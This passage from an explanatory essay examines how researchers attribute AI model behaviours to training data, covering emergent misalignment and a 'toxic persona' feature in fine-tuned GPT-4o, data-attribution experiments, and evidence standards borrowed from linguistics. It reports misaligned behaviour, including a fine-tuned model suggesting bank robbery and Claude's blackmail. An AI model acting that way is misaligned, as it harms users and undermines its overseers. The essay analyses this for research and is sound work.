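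The methods disagree partly because they measure different kinds of similarity. One method that compared words often made errors because the same instructions recurred across many examples. Methods from the other three families sometimes grouped refusals of dangerous requests with statements about the model's knowledge cutoff, although their wording has little in common.

Schoenegger and Roth measured agreement, not accuracy, so their results don't show which method is right. They warn that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make. Suppose four unrelated methods each have a 5% chance of wrongly identifying a particular website as a source. Someone who tries all four has about a 19% chance of getting at least one such result. A researcher can guard against this by naming the method in advance or publishing the results from all of them.

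### A feature is not an origin

Interpretability researchers study a model's activations instead of its data. They can find what inside the model causes a behaviour, but this is easily confused with where the behaviour came from. OpenAI's work on emergent misalignment shows the difference.

Emergent misalignment means that training a model to behave badly in one narrow area makes it behave badly in others. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about subjects including car maintenance. When a user then asked for quick ways to make money, the model suggested robbing a bank.

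To see what had changed inside the model, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a list of activations as a sum of features:

activations ≈ a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

Each v is a feature's fixed direction, and each a is that feature's current strength. Most strengths are zero, so only a few features are active at once. The researchers selected the 1,000 of the autoencoder's 2.1 million features that had strengthened most after fine-tuning on bad advice, and found the ten with the most control over the bad behaviour.

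The most powerful feature was called the "toxic persona". Adding its direction to GPT-4o's activations made the original model give malicious answers, and subtracting it made the misbehaving versions behave better. This is strong evidence that the feature affects behaviour.

The evidence about where the feature came from is much weaker. Wang and colleagues call it a "plausible explanation" that the model learned various personas, including bad ones, in pretraining and that fine-tuning strengthened the bad ones. *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), OpenAI's blog post about the work, is less careful. It states in the introduction that the model "learned this pattern from training on data that describes bad behavior", although it adds "presumably" in the conclusion.

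The post illustrates the feature with the passages that activated it most. In one, German airmen laugh about shooting at crowds. In another, a fan fiction character plots to force Harry Potter to marry her. But the researchers found these passages by searching public datasets, not the pretraining data on which they had trained the autoencoder. The feature responds to the passages whether or not GPT-4o saw them in training, so they don't show which training data gave rise to the feature.

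A feature can respond to text even in an untrained model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced models' learned weights with random ones and trained autoencoders on the activations. In many cases, an AI model could explain the resulting features about as well as those from trained models. But most of the random models' features responded to only one or a few tokens. The toxic persona feature, which responds to morally dubious characters, is far more abstract, so it is very probably a product of training. Heap and colleagues recommend using random models as a routine check.

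Features also depend partly on the tool used to find them. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that autoencoders that differed only in their random starting point shared just 30% of their features in one test. The toxic persona does not seem to be an artifact of one autoencoder's starting point, since *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found a similar feature in Google's Gemma 3. Strengthening that feature made 62% of the model's answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice.

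Vetter and colleagues also investigated where such features come from. They ranked a million web pages by how strongly each activated 23 features from four models. Many of the top pages were about villains, domination or abuse. They then turned pages like these into answers to invented questions and fine-tuned three of the models on them. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6%, in a run where almost a third of the answers were incoherent.

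When another AI model wrote new questions and answers based on the same pages, the rate reached 10.4%, with far fewer incoherent answers. Questions and answers based on random pages produced a rate of 4.0% in the same model. So the subject of the pages mattered, but so did either the question-and-answer format or the machine-written style.

Neither result shows which text originally formed the features, because fine-tuning can strengthen a feature that already exists. The failure of the human-written pages doesn't rule them out as a source either, since a chat model may respond differently to such text than a model in pretraining does. Vetter and colleagues say the direct test would be to add or remove such pages during pretraining or midtraining, which they lacked the resources to do. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) estimates how individual fine-tuning examples affect the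 features behind a model's refusals, but it too covers only the last stage of training.

### Thomason's requisites for models

Thomason sets four requisites because linguists cannot rerun history to see how a language would have developed without contact. Outsiders who study a closed model are in a similar position, and the requisites apply to their claims with only small changes.

The table applies them to six claims from the AI cases: that spam pages taught GPT models certain Chinese phrases, that African raters caused the overuse of "delve", that scanned old books caused the em dashes, that the Nerdy reward caused the goblins, that stories about evil AI caused Claude's blackmail, and that false documents about cakes changed a Gemma model. "Yes" means good evidence, "partly" means some, and "no" means little or none.

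| Requisite | Spam phrases | "Delve" | Em dashes | Goblins | Blackmail | Cakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers used the suspected text, ratings or reward in training | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The model matches the suspected source in several unrelated ways | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| The source had the feature before the model did | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
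| The model lacked the feature before or without that source | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |

Only the claim about cakes meets all four requirements, and in that case the researchers chose the training data themselves and kept the original model for comparison.

The blackmail claim meets only the first requirement, since nobody has shown that stories about evil AI contain this kind of blackmail, or that Claude would have behaved differently without them. The goblin claim does better because OpenAI examined its own rewards. But some users noticed the habit before ChatGPT had a Nerdy personality, so the reward can explain only the later increase.

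The fourth requirement counts against the claim about "delve", because Llama used the word more after Nigerian workers had lost access to the rating platform. The claim only partly meets the third requirement, because there is little evidence that Nigerians use the word more than Americans do.

Thomason also tells linguists to look for causes inside the receiving language. For a model, this means checking whether rewards or training on earlier models' answers could have produced the habit from ordinary text. An outsider usually cannot check this, but can say that it remains possible.

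### Where the evidence differs

A researcher with enough money and access can retrain a model, which would give better evidence than anything in the table. Linguists can't rerun Sardinia's history without its earlier language. Researchers can also keep every intermediate version of a model, whereas linguists rarely have even one recorded ancestor, such as Latin. Researchers can also change a model's activations and observe the effects, as Wang and colleagues did.

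Linguists have other advantages. One is regular sound change, which has no counterpart in models.

Linguists can also compare related languages that developed separately for centuries. Comparing related models is less useful. Two chatbots that share a habit may both have learned it from the same web archive, or one may have learned it from the other's answers, in which case their agreement is closer to one piece of evidence than two.

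Archaeology can show that two peoples met, or that one arrived too late to have influenced the other, without relying on their languages. Outsiders who study AI have some similar evidence, such as court filings that show when Anthropic began scanning books. Like a shipwreck full of foreign pottery, this evidence can show that contact was possible, but not what effect it had.

The largest difference between models and languages is that models are trained with a reward signal. A word that Sardinian speakers did not inherit must have come from another language or from somebody who made it up. Fashion can make a word more popular, but no one scores every sentence people say and adjusts their brains to produce more sentences like the high-scoring ones. Developers do something like this to models, as OpenAI did when it rewarded ChatGPT for mentioning goblins.

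A bizarre mistake such as "vegetative electron microscopy" is much better evidence of unusual training text than overuse of an ordinary word such as "delve".

### Weighing one match

Suppose a researcher suspects that a particular forum shaped a chatbot's style, and gives this a 20% probability at first. The researcher picks one of the chatbot's odd phrases and finds that it is common on the forum. Suppose also that the chance of finding this is 60% if the forum shaped the chatbot's style and 20% if it did not. The finding is then three times as likely if the forum shaped the chatbot's style.

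A probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying by three gives odds of 3 to 4, or a probability of 3/7, which is about 43%. The match has more than doubled the probability, but the claim is still more likely false than true.

The factor of three depends on what else could explain the match. If the only serious alternative were that the forum's members and the chatbot both got the phrase from a popular television series, a match would be just as likely without the forum's influence. The factor would then be one, and the probability would stay at 20%.

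An undisclosed search also weakens the evidence. Suppose the researcher checked ten phrases and reported only one that matched. At least one of the ten would match more than 99.9% of the time if the forum shaped the chatbot, and 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰) if it did not. A reported match is then only 1.12 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so it raises the claim's probability from 20% to about 22%. A reader who doesn't know about the other nine phrases would wrongly put it at 43%.

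The full results would be much more informative. The probability would rise to about 92% if six of the ten phrases matched, but fall below 1% if only one did, even though that match seemed to support the claim on its own.

These figures assume that the phrases are independent. "Goblin" and "gremlin" are not, because anything that makes a chatbot say one is likely to make it say the other. Counting them as two matches would exaggerate the evidence.

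### The burden of proof when the developer has the records

Scholars of Sardinian put the burden of proof on whoever proposes a lost language. This is fair because nobody is withholding records of the language. A model's developer, by contrast, has records of the training data and may have a stake in the answer, for example if the suspected text is under copyright.

The main argument for putting the burden of proof on the developer is that the developer can check far more easily. An outsider may spend months on indirect tests of whether a text was in the training data, when the developer could search the data for it. If a developer could win every dispute by staying silent, it would also have a reason to disclose less or keep fewer records.

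However, an accusation is easy to make and often hard to disprove. A search that finds no copy of a book does not rule out summaries and paraphrases, and disproving a causal claim might require a new training run. Developers also have legitimate reasons to withhold some data, such as users' private conversations. If developers always had the burden of proof, a claim could succeed just because it was too expensive to test.

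A developer's silence is often poor evidence by itself. A developer that refuses all requests for information will refuse whether a claim is true or false, so a probability of 20% should stay at 20%. Silence is stronger evidence when a developer answers selectively. If it publishes 80% of the searches that clear it and only 20% of those that don't, silence is four times as likely when the claim is true, and the probability rises from 20% to 50%.

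A developer's secrecy doesn't make a claim about its data true, but it is a good reason to expect the developer to test the claim. It is reasonable to ask the critic to name the suspected text and say in advance what result would count against the claim. The developer, or an independent auditor with access to the data, could then search for the text and publish the method and result. This would settle many presence claims, and some source claims if the developer had kept records of where it got each text.

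Disclosure by the developer would not settle most causal claims, because the developer may not know the answer either. Anthropic has Claude's training data, but it would still have to train a model without stories about evil AI to find out whether those stories caused the blackmail. A developer's explanation of its own model therefore needs the same evidence as a critic's. Schoenegger and Roth's warning is especially relevant to developers, since usually only they can try a dozen attribution methods on their data and publish the most convenient result.
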